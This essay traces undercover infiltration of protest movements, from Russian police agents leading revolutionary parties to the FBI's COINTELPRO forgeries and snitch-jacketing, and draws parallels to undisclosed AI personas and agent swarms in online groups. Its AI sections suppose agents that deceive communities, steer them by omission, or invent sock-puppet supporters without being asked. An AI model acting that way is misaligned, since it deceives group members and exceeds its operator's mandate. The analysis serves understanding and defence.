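# What undercover infiltration of protest movements shows about AI agents in communities

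## What infiltrators do and what an AI agent in a group is

Infiltration means joining a group under a false identity or purpose on behalf of an outside party. Police forces, intelligence agencies and private employers have used it against protest movements for well over a century. Some infiltrators did little more than listen and report. Others came to lead the groups they were spying on, pushed members into riskier actions, or convinced them that a loyal colleague was a traitor. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now write well enough to join online groups under invented names, and the members may not know they are talking to software. The record of human infiltration gives some idea of what such a participant can do to a community and how communities have protected themselves.

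### Informants, officers and provocateurs

An informant is a private person who reports on a group to the police or an agency, usually for pay or leniency. *A Historical Overview of Informants* (2005), a law school research paper, distinguishes people who give information at a single meeting, sometimes out of civic duty, from confidential informants, whom the police typically pay and meet repeatedly. Movements have mostly had to worry about confidential informants. An undercover officer is a police employee who lives or works in the group under an invented identity. A handler directs an infiltrator and receives the reports.

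FBI handlers either recruited an outsider and sent that person into a group or "turned" someone who already belonged to it, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The committee was a US Senate body that investigated the intelligence agencies. A turned member is harder to spot, because that person has a real past and real friends in the group and only one fact to hide, whereas an undercover officer has to invent and remember a job, a family and a biography. The FBI ordinarily gathered political intelligence through both kinds of informant. The committee cited a government audit in which the FBI had used informants in 85 per cent of the domestic intelligence investigations studied, and electronic surveillance in only 5 per cent.

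An agent provocateur is an infiltrator who urges or helps a group to do something illegal or self-defeating. The term describes conduct, so it can apply to either an informant or an officer.

Much of the argument about infiltration is about the difference between watching a group and steering it, where steering means changing what the group wants, what it does or whom it trusts. Deflem (1992), in *The Invisibilities of Social Control*, reviewed the American sociologist Gary Marx's work on covert policing and distinguished undercover work from passive surveillance because the agent has to deceive or provoke somebody. Unlike a hidden microphone, a person in the room votes, volunteers for jobs and takes sides in quarrels, so it is hard to watch a group from inside without steering it at least a little.

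Steering can also be well meant. In 1973 the FBI recruited Mary Jo Cook to join the Buffalo chapter of Vietnam Veterans Against the War. She told the Church Committee that she understood her job as reporting on the veterans and keeping things calm as "a voice of reason", and her handler gave similar testimony. By their account, the FBI was using Cook to shape how a political group behaved, although she was not a provocateur. Even a silent informant can have an effect once people suspect one is present. The committee argued that fear of an informant's report could keep citizens away from lawful meetings.

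### How reporting turns into provoking

In the title of a 1974 article, Marx called the provocateur and the informant a neglected category of movement participant, and he returned to the subject for two decades. He argued that someone sent to report might begin to provoke mostly because of the pressures of the role, though he also found some cases where headquarters had planned the provocation.

Infiltrators first need credibility. *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements* (Marx, 1979) points out that they have to help the group to stay in it. In a group that breaks the law, the helpful act may be a crime. The FBI formally told its informants to keep out of violence, but one informant in the Ku Klux Klan described beating people with blackjacks and chairs while on the government's payroll. An FBI agent who handled a Klan informant told the Church Committee that "he couldn't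 be an angel and be a good informant." The need for credibility can also stop an infiltrator from intervening. *Recent Developments In Undercover Policing* (Marx, 1995) describes a Dallas officer who watched members of a group he had joined rape a woman. He pretended to be ill to avoid taking part, and later explained that he had not wanted to ruin his credibility.

Infiltrators also bring things the group lacks. Volunteers are usually short of money, time and practical skill, and someone who is paid to be there may have all three. Robert Hardy, an FBI informant among Catholic opponents of the Vietnam War, gave training and equipment to the people who raided a draft board office in Camden, New Jersey, in 1971. By his own account, he taught them to cut glass quietly, open filing cabinets without a key and walk along the edge of a roof. They already opposed the draft, and Hardy's help made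 a burglary feasible.

An informant whose income depends on there being a case also has a reason to make sure there is one. According to figures Marx collected, American federal agencies spent 43 million dollars on informants in 1987 and about 100 million by 1995, and a 1988 law let prosecutors give informants up to a quarter of the assets seized in a case. When prosecutors accused Qubilah Shabazz, a daughter of Malcolm X, of hiring a killer to avenge her father, the informant turned out to have started 38 of their 40 telephone calls. These examples come from criminal investigations, which aim at arrests. Political investigations seldom reach court, and their handlers look for information instead. The incentive is probably weaker there, but a handler might still stop paying an informant who has nothing to report.

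What the handler wants also matters, and handlers do not always put it in writing. Marx's *Ironies of Social Control* quotes a police manual that allowed officers to suggest an offence to a suspect, to become close enough to overcome the suspect's doubts about them, and to offer the opportunity more than once. More often the pressure is indirect. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, was convinced that communists were behind the civil rights movement. When a first investigation found no link, he pressed a senior assistant to keep looking until one was found. Marx observed that a security agency can treat a finding of "no threat" as a sign of careless work, or even as a trick by the target. Subordinates in such an agency learn which reports are welcome. Secrecy makes this worse, because few people outside the operation can check what the infiltrator did to obtain the report.

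Marx built this account from hearings, court cases, press reports and his own interviews with police. It explains well how provocation can arise without anyone ordering it, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens. Cook's instructions to calm the veterans also show that a handler can want the opposite of provocation.

### Effects on goals, tactics and trust

Infiltrators can affect a group in three ways, and the cases in later sections, human and AI, are examined for all of them.

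An infiltrator might change a group's goals by winning a leadership post and rewriting the programme, or by founding a rival organisation that draws supporters towards a more moderate or more extreme version of the cause. According to Marx, American authorities created such organisations in the 1960s and early 1970s, including student and Klan groups.

An effect on tactics changes what the group does to pursue goals it already had. Hardy's burglary lessons are one example. Cook's calming influence is another, because it steered the group away from confrontation.

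Infiltrators can damage trust by changing whom members believe. The crudest method is snitch-jacketing, making a genuine member look like an informant. It was one of many techniques the FBI used across 2,370 covert actions against domestic groups between 1956 and 1971. Marx noticed that this kind of damage sustains itself. Once members know that informants exist, anyone can use the accusation in an ordinary quarrel, and members can easily blame infiltration for failures that had other causes. Trust can therefore suffer long after the infiltrator has gone, or in a group that never had one.

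Infiltration may not have the effect its sponsor wanted. Marx also found that official attention could convince activists that they mattered, bring them closer together and make taking part more exciting. An infiltrator who works hard to be accepted may end up strengthening the group.

### Language models as group members

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given the last fifty messages from a group chat and a description of a member called Anna, it will write something Anna might plausibly say next. On its own, it only writes text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to software that can act, and run the two in a loop. The software supplies a goal and a description of the situation. The model writes the next step, such as reading a thread, sending a private message or opening an account. The software carries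 out that step, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model. The loop can run for a long time without anyone watching it.

Holding an identity for months mostly requires keeping records. A model normally retains nothing from one session to the next, so the software stores notes saying that Anna is 34, works nights at a hospital, dislikes the treasurer, and promised Tom in March that she would help with the banner. Before Anna next writes to Tom, the software looks up the relevant notes and gives them to the model. The operator can replace the model with a newer one and keep Anna's history intact. An undercover officer has to remember most of this under stress. A missing or mistaken note may lead Anna to contradict herself, but people forget things too, and other members may overlook it.

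Anna is an AI persona, an invented human identity whose messages are written by a language model. A persona doesn't always involve an agent, because a person might read each draft and press "send". Some agents also don't pretend to be human, such as the openly labelled bots that many groups use to welcome newcomers or remove spam. This report focuses on undisclosed AI participants, which are agents or personas that a group's members haven't been told are AI.

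One clear difference between AI agents and human infiltrators is how many can be deployed at once. Nelson (2013), a former American counterintelligence agent, wrote that a social movement is always physically local because each person in it can be in only one place. That has limited infiltrators as much as activists. Software cannot attend meetings in person, but online an operator can run a persona in each of several hundred groups, or several in the same group as sock puppets, extra accounts that make one actor look like many. Researchers call coordinated personas with lasting identities an AI swarm.

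Various parties may deploy undisclosed AI participants. A state may want to sway opinion in another country, and a police force may want intelligence or evidence. A company may be selling a product or the personas themselves. Researchers may want to measure how persuasive a model is with people who do not know they are in an experiment. An agent may also create such participants without being asked. An operator might tell an agent to get a proposal accepted by a volunteer project, and the agent might invent a few supporters because that seems likely to work. "Infiltrator" is a poor term for these supporters because no outside party sent them in, but the volunteers would be in much the same position as if one had.

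Some of the pressures Marx describes apply to software in much the same way. A new account in a volunteer group earns its standing by being useful, and a language model can offer help that most such groups lack, such as translating, taking minutes or writing code at any hour. An agent earns no wage, but developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that score well, and operators will tend to keep whichever set-up gets results. Either practice could favour an agent that makes something happen over one that reports that nothing did. An operator's instructions may be a few lines long and leave the choice of means to the agent. In other ways, agents and human infiltrators differ. Deflem mentions that undercover police can suffer stress and guilt, but no such strain obliges an operator to withdraw software. An operator can also save every word an agent reads and writes, whereas for many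 human informants the only record is what they chose to tell their handlers.

### Gaps in the evidence

We know mainly about the infiltrators who were exposed. Marx (1984), in *Notes On The Discovery, Collection, And Assessment Of Hidden And Dirty Data*, asked how many cover-ups succeed for each one that comes to light, and whether discovery mostly results from incompetence or bad luck. Nobody knows the answers for infiltration. The Church Committee noted that members of a group seldom learn that an FBI intelligence informant is among them, because intelligence investigations almost never end in a prosecution. The committee withheld informants' names unless they were already public.

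Cases tend to become public when something goes badly wrong. Gary Rowe informed on the Klan in Birmingham, Alabama, from 1959 to 1965. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance*, his role came out at the trial of three Klansmen for murdering the civil rights worker Viola Liuzzo. Rowe had been in the car with them. If he had only sat through six years of meetings, few people would know his name. The public record therefore probably overrepresents provocateurs relative to infiltrators who only watched. It may also miss the most skilful steering, because members would remember the idea as their own.

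Counts have this problem too. The Nation's *The Wonderful American World of Informers and Agents Provocateurs* reports the journalist Trevor Aaronson's tally of American terrorism-related prosecutions up to 2011. Of 508 defendants, 158 faced charges after FBI stings, and 49 of those 158, a little under a third, had joined plots that a provocateur led. But the tally starts from prosecutions, so it leaves out every informant whose reports led to no charge. Known AI cases are similarly skewed towards careless operators and researchers who published what they had done.

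A group's later course also rarely shows what it would have done without the infiltrator. Small radical groups often split, so Marx asked whether a split in a group with an informant was the informant's work or the usual tendency of such groups. For comparison, he looked at the years from 1924 to 1936, when the FBI gave up domestic intelligence, and found no sudden rise in what movements achieved. Nor did movements flourish after 1975, when the FBI and local police cut back again. Both comparisons are rough, since the Depression fell in the first period and the Vietnam War had just ended in the second. Marx concluded that government agents were one influence among many nationally, but were often decisive for particular people, groups and events, though not always in the way they had hoped. Evidence can also support claims on that smaller scale. Minutes and testimony may show who first proposed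 a break-in and who brought the tools, but there is no equivalent record of why a movement declined.

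## Police agents at the head of Russian revolutionary parties

Early in the twentieth century, two paid agents of the Russian secret police, the Okhrana, became leaders of the parties they were informing on. Yevno Azef ran the Combat Organization, the assassination squad of the Socialist Revolutionaries, a party that hoped to lead the peasants against the tsar. Roman Malinovsky sat on the Central Committee of the Bolsheviks, Lenin's wing of the Marxist Social Democratic party, and led their deputies in the Duma, the Russian parliament.

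Their comrades later called both men agents provocateurs, but we can infer little from the label because Russian revolutionaries used it for any secret informer inside a party (Lauchlan, 2002, *Russian Hide-and-Seek*).

### Azef and the Combat Organization

Azef offered his services to the police in 1893 while living among Russian exiles in Germany, according to Russian Life (2006). The police paid him 100 rubles a month and later suggested that he would be more useful in Russia, Spartacus Educational reports. He joined the Socialist Revolutionaries, argued for armed terror and won a seat on their Central Committee. He became the right-hand man of Grigory Gershuni, who led the party's assassination squad, the Combat Organization, and took over when the police arrested Gershuni in 1903. The police now had an informant close to the party's most secret plans, but he could keep that position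 only by running the squad.

Under Azef's leadership, the organisation's members killed two of the most powerful men in the country. In July 1904 Egor Sazonov threw a bomb at Vyacheslav von Plehve, the interior minister, whose ministry ran the police who were paying Azef. In February 1905 another member killed Grand Duke Sergei Alexandrovich, the tsar's uncle. After that the organisation achieved very little. Admiral Dubasov survived its attack in 1906, and the party's regional squads, which had more success, acted independently of Azef.

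Historians still disagree about whom Azef was serving. *The Azef Affair* (Badcock, 2000) reviews a biography by Anna Geifman, who argues that Azef was never a double agent and always tried to sabotage the organisation he led. In her account, he told the police enough to save Plehve, but they bungled it. She argues that he then claimed credit inside the party for killings he had little to do with, while his deputy, Boris Savinkov, did the real planning. *Yevno Azef* (Varfolomeev, 2013) uses the records of a commission that investigated the old regime in 1917, and concludes that Azef was a double agent and an "architect" of terror. Boris Nicolaievsky's much older biography portrays a man "loyal to no one but himself", in the words of ericlee.info's review, *Aseff*.

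The record from 1906 onwards fits Geifman's view best. The police foiled nearly all of the central organisation's plots, which is hard to explain if Azef, its leader, was trying to make them succeed. The evidence from earlier years is less clear. Badcock found the case against provocation convincing overall, but thought Azef might have been complicit in some attacks, and noted that Geifman never quite rules out that he helped make bombs.

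The witnesses all had something to protect. Police officials insisted that Azef had only informed, since otherwise they had been paying an accomplice in the murder of their own minister. The revolutionaries had reason to believe he was an accomplice, because that turned their humiliation into a government scandal. Azef lied to both. He may also have let an occasional plot go ahead, because a terrorist leader whose plots always failed would not have stayed leader for long.

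### Burtsev's investigation

*The Sherlock Holmes of the Revolution* (Kronenhitter, 1967), an article in a CIA journal, describes a letter that a veiled woman delivered to the party in 1905. It named two police spies, an ex-convict called "T." and the engineer Azef. The revolutionaries took it for an Okhrana trick because Azef was their chief organiser of terror. Azef recognised "T." as a man named Tatarov and called for an inquiry. Tatarov contradicted himself under questioning, and the party had him killed on Azef's proposal. The letter was right about both men, but Azef had used the accusation against Tatarov to deflect suspicion from himself.

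Vladimir Burtsev, a veteran revolutionary who edited a historical journal, thought Azef had been suspiciously keen to see Tatarov dead. Burtsev sat on none of the party's committees, so he investigated from outside by reviewing its failed operations. He noticed that Azef was almost never present at an attack. Azef was also the only person who knew every team's plans, and the police eventually made arrests in each team but never caught him.

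Mikhail Bakai, a defector from the Warsaw Okhrana, then supplied a code name, Raskin. The agent with that name had told the police that Bakai was planning to defect. Only a few party leaders had known about Bakai, and Azef was the only one of them who had been in Warsaw at the time. Burtsev later saw Azef riding through St Petersburg in an open cab during a wave of arrests.

All this was circumstantial, and when Burtsev began to talk about it, the Central Committee decided to act against him. Savinkov tried to change his mind by telling him in confidence what Azef had done in various operations, but this gave Burtsev more information. In 1908 Burtsev arranged to meet Alexei Lopukhin, a former director of the police department, as if by chance on a train between Berlin and Cologne. After a long conversation, Lopukhin said he had never heard of Raskin but knew of one provocateur, an engineer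 named Azef.

Lopukhin's motives remain uncertain. He had already turned against his old colleagues. In 1906 he had told the prime minister that a secret section at police headquarters was printing antisemitic leaflets, as Lauchlan recounts in *The Accidental Terrorist* (2001). But Geifman argued in *The Exposure of Azef, a Modern 'Judas'* (1997) that the revolutionaries probably coerced Lopukhin, and warned against relying only on Burtsev and the party's account.

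The party still put Burtsev on trial for his accusations, with three of the most popular Russian revolutionaries as judges. One of them, Vera Figner, suggested that Burtsev should kill himself. Burtsev then broke his promise not to name Lopukhin. Some leaders suspected that Lopukhin's statement was another police manoeuvre, so they sent a committee member, Andrei Argunov, to St Petersburg to check it. Azef hurried there too, and he and his handler, General Gerasimov, pressed Lopukhin to retract the statement. Lopukhin confirmed it to Argunov and told him about the pressure, which Azef would have had no reason to apply if he were innocent. In January 1909 a majority of the Central Committee voted to kill Azef immediately. A minority who still hoped that he could clear himself won a delay, and he escaped.

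The scandal ended the organisation he had led. The Central Committee resigned and regional groups fell into disarray. Savinkov tried to rebuild the Combat Organization but failed, and the party abandoned it in 1911.

### Malinovsky's rise

Malinovsky was a gifted organiser before he became a police agent. From 1906 to 1909 he was secretary of the St Petersburg metalworkers' union, one of the biggest in the city. Badayev, a fellow Bolshevik deputy, reconstructed what happened next in *The Bolsheviks in the Tsarist Duma*, using police files and evidence from Malinovsky's trial. Badayev wrote as an angry former colleague, but many of the details come from the police chiefs who had run Malinovsky.

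Malinovsky began informing for the police in Moscow in 1910, after an arrest. Badayev believed he had volunteered, while Malinovsky told the court that the police had threatened to reveal his criminal past. He reported on meetings, members' real and assumed names, and the addresses where the party stored its literature. To protect him, the police would arrest him with everyone else at an illegal meeting and let him go a few days later. Sometimes they released the whole group and rearrested the others over the next couple of weeks.

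In 1912 Malinovsky joined the Bolshevik Central Committee and decided to stand for the Duma, where a seat would bring him a higher police salary and a public career. The interior minister approved. The law barred anyone with a criminal conviction from standing, so the secret police helped him get a false certificate through bribery. Candidates also needed to have worked at the same factory for six months. When a foreman threatened to dismiss Malinovsky shortly before he reached six months, the police locked up the foreman until after the election.

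As a deputy, Malinovsky received 500 rubles a month from the police, later 700. He met their director, Stepan Beletsky, in private rooms at restaurants, where they worked through a prepared list of questions. Beletsky learned about the finances of *Pravda*, the Bolsheviks' legal daily, from him and could time fines and confiscations for when the paper was weakest. Malinovsky also handed over the names of its donors and subscribers. When Yakov Sverdlov, an escaped exile, was hiding in Badayev's flat, Malinovsky helped him over the back wall and then telephoned the police with the address of his next hiding place. He betrayed Stalin by telling the police which concert Stalin planned to attend.

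Malinovsky informed on the party more than he steered it. Badayev noticed that in his speeches Malinovsky avoided the revolutionary passages that the party wanted, and that he arranged for police at open-air meetings to cut him off at an agreed point. In December 1912 Malinovsky read out the Social Democratic deputies' joint statement of their programme, which had taken weeks of argument over every phrase. He skipped a long passage that criticised the Duma and demanded the sovereignty of the people. Badayev recalled that when his colleagues asked about it, Malinovsky said he didn't know how it had happened.

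### The split with the Mensheviks

The police also wanted to keep the Social Democrats divided. The party's leadership had split in 1903 into the Bolsheviks and the more moderate Mensheviks, but in the Duma the six Bolshevik and seven Menshevik deputies still formed a single group. A police letter of 18 December 1912, which appears in Spartacus Educational's *Roman Malinovsky*, discussed inducing the Bolsheviks to break away and noted that Lenin was in favour.

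The group split in the autumn of 1913, and Malinovsky had been able to work towards a split without disobeying either of his masters. How much he contributed is unclear. Executed Today's *1918 Roman Malinovsky tinker tailor soldier spy* (2013) describes him as deepening the mistrust between the two factions. He was well placed to do that, but the letter is evidence only of what the police hoped for, and doesn't show that the split depended on him.

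The other Bolshevik deputies also had grievances. Badayev complained that Mensheviks represented the Duma group on nineteen of the twenty-six commissions where it had seats. The six Bolshevik deputies accused the seven Mensheviks of using their one-vote majority to keep Bolsheviks off the budget commission, the most important one. A party conference had already discussed whether to risk a split, and Lenin (1913) argued the six deputies' case publicly in *Material on the Conflict Within the Social-Democratic Duma Group*.

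These are all Bolshevik sources, and they naturally present the break as the Mensheviks' fault. But the five remaining deputies carried on as a separate group after Malinovsky left in 1914, which suggests he wasn't the only thing keeping them apart from the Mensheviks. In Lauchlan's view, the story that the Okhrana largely propped up the Bolsheviks to weaken the Social Democrats is part of a myth about the secret police. Malinovsky may have made the split easier or brought it forward, but Lenin was working for it anyway.

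### Why the leaders ignored the warnings

In February 1913 the police decided to arrest Elena Rozmirovich, a Bolshevik married to fellow party member Alexander Troyanovsky. Malinovsky advised them to arrest her in Kiev, well away from him. When Beletsky later showed him a letter about the case, Malinovsky "became hysterical" and demanded her release. According to Spartacus Educational, the release convinced Troyanovsky that an agent was involved, and the evidence he gathered pointed to Malinovsky. Troyanovsky and Nikolai Bukharin asked the Central Committee to try Malinovsky in a party court. Lenin called their action worse than treason and threatened to expel them if they kept spreading the rumour.

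In May 1914 Malinovsky suddenly resigned from the Duma and left the country. Vladimir Junkovsky, a new deputy interior minister, had decided to get rid of him, and the police gave him 6,000 rubles to go. Junkovsky told the chairman of the Duma that Malinovsky was a police agent, and the chairman kept it secret. The Mensheviks announced that he had been an agent, but the Bolshevik deputies condemned him only for deserting his post. Ralph Carter Elwood's biography, in a passage posted to the pen-l mailing list (2012), describes him two years later in a German prisoner-of-war camp, running a library and giving lectures for the Bolsheviks. Lenin was again asking for his advice.

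The revolution of 1917 opened the police archives, which settled the matter. In *Prosecute Rodzyanko and Junkovsky for Concealing an Agent Provocateur!*, Lenin then demanded that the two officials be prosecuted for their silence. Malinovsky returned to Russia voluntarily in 1918, and a revolutionary tribunal tried him and had him shot.

The leaders had some reason to dismiss these warnings. A police force that wanted to cripple a party might well try to discredit its best people, so the more a man had achieved, the more an accusation against him looked like a police trick. The accusers were also easy to discount, because Burtsev was an outsider with a theory and the Mensheviks were rivals who gained from the charge. The Socialist Revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks also had a lot to lose if the accusations were true. Azef was a hero to most Socialist Revolutionaries, and Lenin prized Malinovsky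 as a genuine worker who was also a good speaker. Both parties treated a long record of useful work as proof of loyalty, although an agent needed the same record to rise within the party.

### Did Malinovsky help to build the party?

Revolutionary parties gave posts and secrets to people who got things done, and activist groups in Britain later did the same with undercover officers. An infiltrator who wants influence therefore has to do real work, and the group keeps the benefit.

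In *"Left-Wing" Communism* (1920), Lenin wrote that the police agent Malinovsky sent scores of the best Bolsheviks to prison and death. But to win the party's confidence, he wrote, Malinovsky had to help it set up legal daily papers, which educated tens of thousands of new Bolsheviks. In an earlier statement, which Badayev quotes, Lenin reasoned that the police had expected the Bolsheviks to organise an armed rising and wanted a man at the centre of it, but their agent instead had to protect *Pravda* and the Duma group.

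Malinovsky had little influence over what *Pravda* printed, since Lenin and Grigory Zinoviev wrote for it daily and party resolutions set its line. Shortly before he resigned, he urged the Bolshevik deputies to walk out of the Duma and appeal to the masses, but they refused. Badayev thought that Malinovsky's public work for the party had probably become more than the police dared to allow, though he also suspected jealousy between new and old police officials.

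But Lenin leaves out what would have happened without Malinovsky. The Bolsheviks would presumably have put up another worker, and an honest deputy could have helped *Pravda* without giving the police its donor list. By Lenin's account, the police removed Malinovsky's rivals for the seat, so they may have won the party a seat it would otherwise have lost. That would have helped the party, but much less than the arrests hurt it. The wave of strikes that brought the Bolsheviks new supporters had other causes. Lenin was also defending himself against the Mensheviks, who were attacking him for having let a police agent onto the Central Committee.

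The police could not use Malinovsky to stop the Bolsheviks' open work, because his cover required him to do some of it. Lenin thought that combining legal and illegal work had limited the damage, and Azef's case supports this view. The Combat Organization worked entirely in secret and only Azef knew all its plans, so it barely outlived his exposure. The Bolsheviks' newspaper and Duma speeches were public, so other people could check them and carry them on.

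### A helpful AI participant

An undisclosed AI participant could gain influence in the same way. An agent that writes the minutes, keeps the contact list and prepares public statements may help a group run better. But the members could not tell from its good work who operates it or why, and the operator would have the kind of information that Beletsky got from Malinovsky.

An AI agent could also steer the group by leaving things out. Malinovsky's colleagues noticed the missing passage because they had argued over the text for weeks. People who ask an agent for a first draft and skim the result have nothing to compare it with, unless they settle the main points before drafting starts. A group could also have different participants write its statements and hold its membership list, and make sure someone else can do each job if the agent disappears.

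## How the FBI turned activists against one another, 1956–1971

The Okhrana needed Azef and Malinovsky to stay inside their parties for years, but the FBI found that it could also damage a group with a letter or a telephone call, sometimes without an informant inside. Between 1956 and 1971 it ran secret programmes called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", in which agents targeted American political groups with methods developed against foreign spies. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), for which staff studied more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and questioned many of the agents involved.

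### Five programmes

The FBI first targeted the Communist Party, in August 1956. Prosecutors had been charging the party's leaders under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. FBI officials later testified that they needed another way to weaken the party because Supreme Court rulings had made further prosecutions impossible. They had the timing slightly wrong, since the main rulings came in 1957. The FBI added programmes against the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, "black nationalist" groups in 1967, and the student and antiwar New Left in 1968. The later categories were loose. Nobody at the FBI could define the New Left, and agents listed Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference as a black nationalist "hate group".

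Field offices usually proposed the actions, and an assistant director or someone more senior in Washington had to approve them. They proposed 3,247 actions and headquarters approved 2,370, or about three a week. More than half of the approved actions, 1,388, were against the Communist Party, and only 45 were against the Socialist Workers. NCJRS (1997), an American criminal justice library, gives a figure of about 285 for the New Left. Many actions were trivial, such as sending a magazine article to a university. But about 28 per cent aimed to turn members of a group, or groups that might have been allies, against one another.

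### Letters in other people's names

Agents tried to write as someone the reader would believe, and they usually built on an existing doubt or dispute. In St. Louis in 1970, two informants reported that a man had been asking suspicious questions about his wife and the Black men in ACTION, a biracial civil rights group in which she was an officer. She was also a leader in a local women's peace organisation. The informants did not know whether she was having an affair, but the field office wrote anonymously to the husband to confirm his suspicions, hoping both organisations would lose her. Four months later it reported that the couple had separated, and conceded that the letter was "probably not the sole cause".

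The same approach worked between organisations, where an agent could aggravate an existing disagreement by making one side sound insulting. The New Mobe, an antiwar coalition, was debating a proposal about money for the BUF, a Black organisation in Washington, when it received a letter signed "Rev. Moore" that demanded 25,000 dollars immediately. Kennedy and Alderman report in *In Our Defense* that an FBI agent wrote the letter. Arthur Waskow, who had favoured the proposal, recalled that the original request was negotiable and that the letter's offensive tone caused the trouble.

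In 1967 FBI agents wrote to Klan members as the "National Intelligence Committee", supposedly a secret disciplinary body of the Klan. In the committee's name, they dismissed the Klan's leader in North Carolina and suspended its national head, Robert Shelton. Shelton complained to the postal inspectors and to the FBI, which told him that the matter was outside its jurisdiction. Agents then used his complaint as a pretext to ask the postal inspectors whether they planned to investigate.

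False information could also spoil a channel that a group depended on. Before the Democratic convention of 1968, antiwar organisers handed out forms on which people in Chicago could offer beds to visiting demonstrators. The local FBI office copied the form and sent in 217 with invented names and addresses. After some demonstrators had made long journeys to look for these addresses, the organisers discarded every form, including the genuine offers, because they could not tell which were fake.

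### Informants who raised divisive questions

Informants started arguments in person. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced his predecessor Stalin, and American Communists quarrelled bitterly over what this meant for them. The FBI told its informants to keep the quarrel going. A paper prepared for Hoover's 1958 briefing of the Cabinet said that selected informants had learned to raise controversial issues within the party, and that many had risen to higher positions in the process. This was Hoover's own account, but it suggests an infiltrator can cause trouble without losing standing, perhaps especially in a party that admired people who argued well about doctrine.

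In Los Angeles, an informant in Students for a Democratic Society, the largest New Left group, hinted that the head of one faction was spending the group's money on drugs and that another leader had embezzled funds elsewhere. The field office reported fist fights at meetings and threatening telephone calls in the early morning. In San Diego, an informant was to "raise the question" of whether an unmarried leader of thirty was homosexual. Agents expected the question to become a rumour on its own. An informant is also much harder to hold to account for asking a question than for making an accusation.

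### Invented organisations and "Lester Johnson"

The FBI sometimes invented whole organisations. Informants founded a Klan group to draw members away from the United Klans of America. At its height the group had 250 members, some of whom did not know who was behind it. Headquarters also approved a plan, never carried out, to create a chapter of the W.E.B. DuBois Clubs, a left-wing youth organisation, made up entirely of informants and fictitious people. The chapter was meant to waste the Communist Party's money, drift away from the party line until the party expelled it, and then complain of a Stalinist purge.

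Other organisations existed only on paper. For at least two years, Communists received newsletters attacking their party from a Marxist position, sent by a "Committee for Expansion of Socialist Thought in America" that had no members. Truthout's *the fbi is the enemy of the left* describes another probable FBI creation, the "Ad Hoc Committee for a Marxist-Leninist Party". A man called Herb tried to recruit a Communist called Kirk into it. Both were FBI informants, but neither knew that the other was. Kirk had been assigned to spy on the party and Herb to disrupt it.

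In 1966 the FBI's Detroit field office noticed a militant anti-communist group that was eager to act but knew little about how the local Communist Party worked. Agents proposed to take over the group's activities without its members realising that the FBI was interested. They invented a man called "Lester Johnson", and in his name they wrote letters, made phone calls, offered money and suggested activities. The group distributed leaflets against a left-wing lawyer who was running for a judgeship, and disrupted a dinner at which an alleged Communist was to speak. When it broke up an antidraft meeting at a Methodist church, "Johnson" sent congratulations and more information about one of the speakers. He also suggested picketing a Communist official's home.

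Johnson influenced the group's tactics by choosing targets and rewarding members when they acted. He did not change its goals, since it was already fiercely anti-communist. Like Robert Hardy with his burglary lessons, he offered what the group lacked, in this case money, information and encouragement. Unlike Hardy, who had to be there in person, Johnson never met the group. Its members apparently treated a generous stranger who agreed with them as a supporter, and the Church Committee reported no sign that anyone asked to meet him.

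### The San Diego draft counsellor

The FBI used snitch-jacketing in all five programmes. Agents cast suspicion on members through rumours, anonymous letters and calls, and forged informants' reports. Another method was to stage a scene for witnesses. In South Carolina, a police officer picked up two members of a student antiwar committee, supposedly to ask about drugs. While they were with him, his radio operator called with a prearranged message that the head of their committee had just phoned and wanted him to contact her.

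In San Diego, the FBI used one remark to turn activists against a man who advised people about the military draft at the city's Message Information Center. He had happened to be present when federal agents arrested one man for a draft offence, and had been at a house where activists slept shortly before agents arrested a second man there. The field office wrote to headquarters about him on 17 February 1969 and received a reply on 6 March. At a meeting of the Center, a real informant then said it was "strange" that both arrests had come soon after the counsellor learned where the men were. By 30 April, the office reported that members of the Center and related groups across the area had "completely ostracized" him.

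The informant did not need to lie about the arrests, because the counsellor had known where both men were. If the others had checked, they would have found the facts were right. Someone they trusted had made the remark and left them to draw the conclusion themselves. The counsellor could not prove that he had not made a telephone call. Only comparing him with everyone else who knew the two locations might have helped him, and that might also have exposed the informant.

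The field office is our only source for how complete the ostracism was, but the episode shows why a group's search for infiltrators can work against it. In January 1969 Bobby Seale, a leader of the Black Panther Party, was purging the party of suspected informants. FBI headquarters told its offices to exploit the purge by spreading suspicion about senior members. George Moore, who supervised the programmes against Black groups, testified that agents might label an innocent person an informant to protect a real one who had come under suspicion. A group that expels people because of such suspicions may lose more genuine members than infiltrators.

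Labeling someone an informer could get them killed if their group had killed suspected informers before. In February 1971, FBI headquarters refused to let a field office label an imprisoned Panther an informer because it might get him killed. A month later, it approved two similar proposals. Moore said he knew of nobody who had died as a result. When he was asked whether that was luck or planning, he answered, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

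### The forged report on William Albertson

William Albertson had belonged to the Communist Party since the late 1920s and was its executive secretary in New York. FBI officials targeted him because they thought he was one of the party's most capable organisers. His usefulness to the party didn't protect him from a false accusation, though Azef's had shielded Azef from true ones.

The FBI had been considering this kind of forgery for years. In *Forgery by Typewriter*, Green (1984) published letters from 1959 and 1960 in which Hoover and the head of the New York office discussed which Communist leader to frame. Hoover explained that simulating two handwritten pages would take about 24 hours of continuous work, and that altering a typewriter to match a known one would take weeks. The target's name is blacked out, so he may not have been Albertson. In June 1964 the FBI's laboratory forged an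 informant's report in Albertson's handwriting, using the same paper and type of ballpoint pen that he used.

According to the FBI's file, someone had just given Albertson a lift when agents got into the car and left the report on the seat where he had been sitting. Dickinson College's *Who was William Albertson?* says they left it in his own car, which he had lent to a friend. The report soon reached the party's leaders. Green, a party official, recalled that the leaders had the handwriting examined by experts, who said it was Albertson's. The party expelled him on 7 July, less than two weeks after the agents planted the report, and its newspaper wrote of "irrefutable evidence".

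The party's check could show only whether the handwriting looked like Albertson's. It could not rule out a skilled forger, and a police laboratory was a likely place to find one. The leaders also had no good explanation for why a careful spy would leave such a report in a car. Albertson said the next day that the FBI had framed him, but a guilty man would have said the same. The party withdrew a scholarship from his son, and Albertson and his wife had to change jobs and move house. The FBI noted with satisfaction that the leaders were worrying about how much he had told it. Albertson died in 1972, still trying to clear his name.

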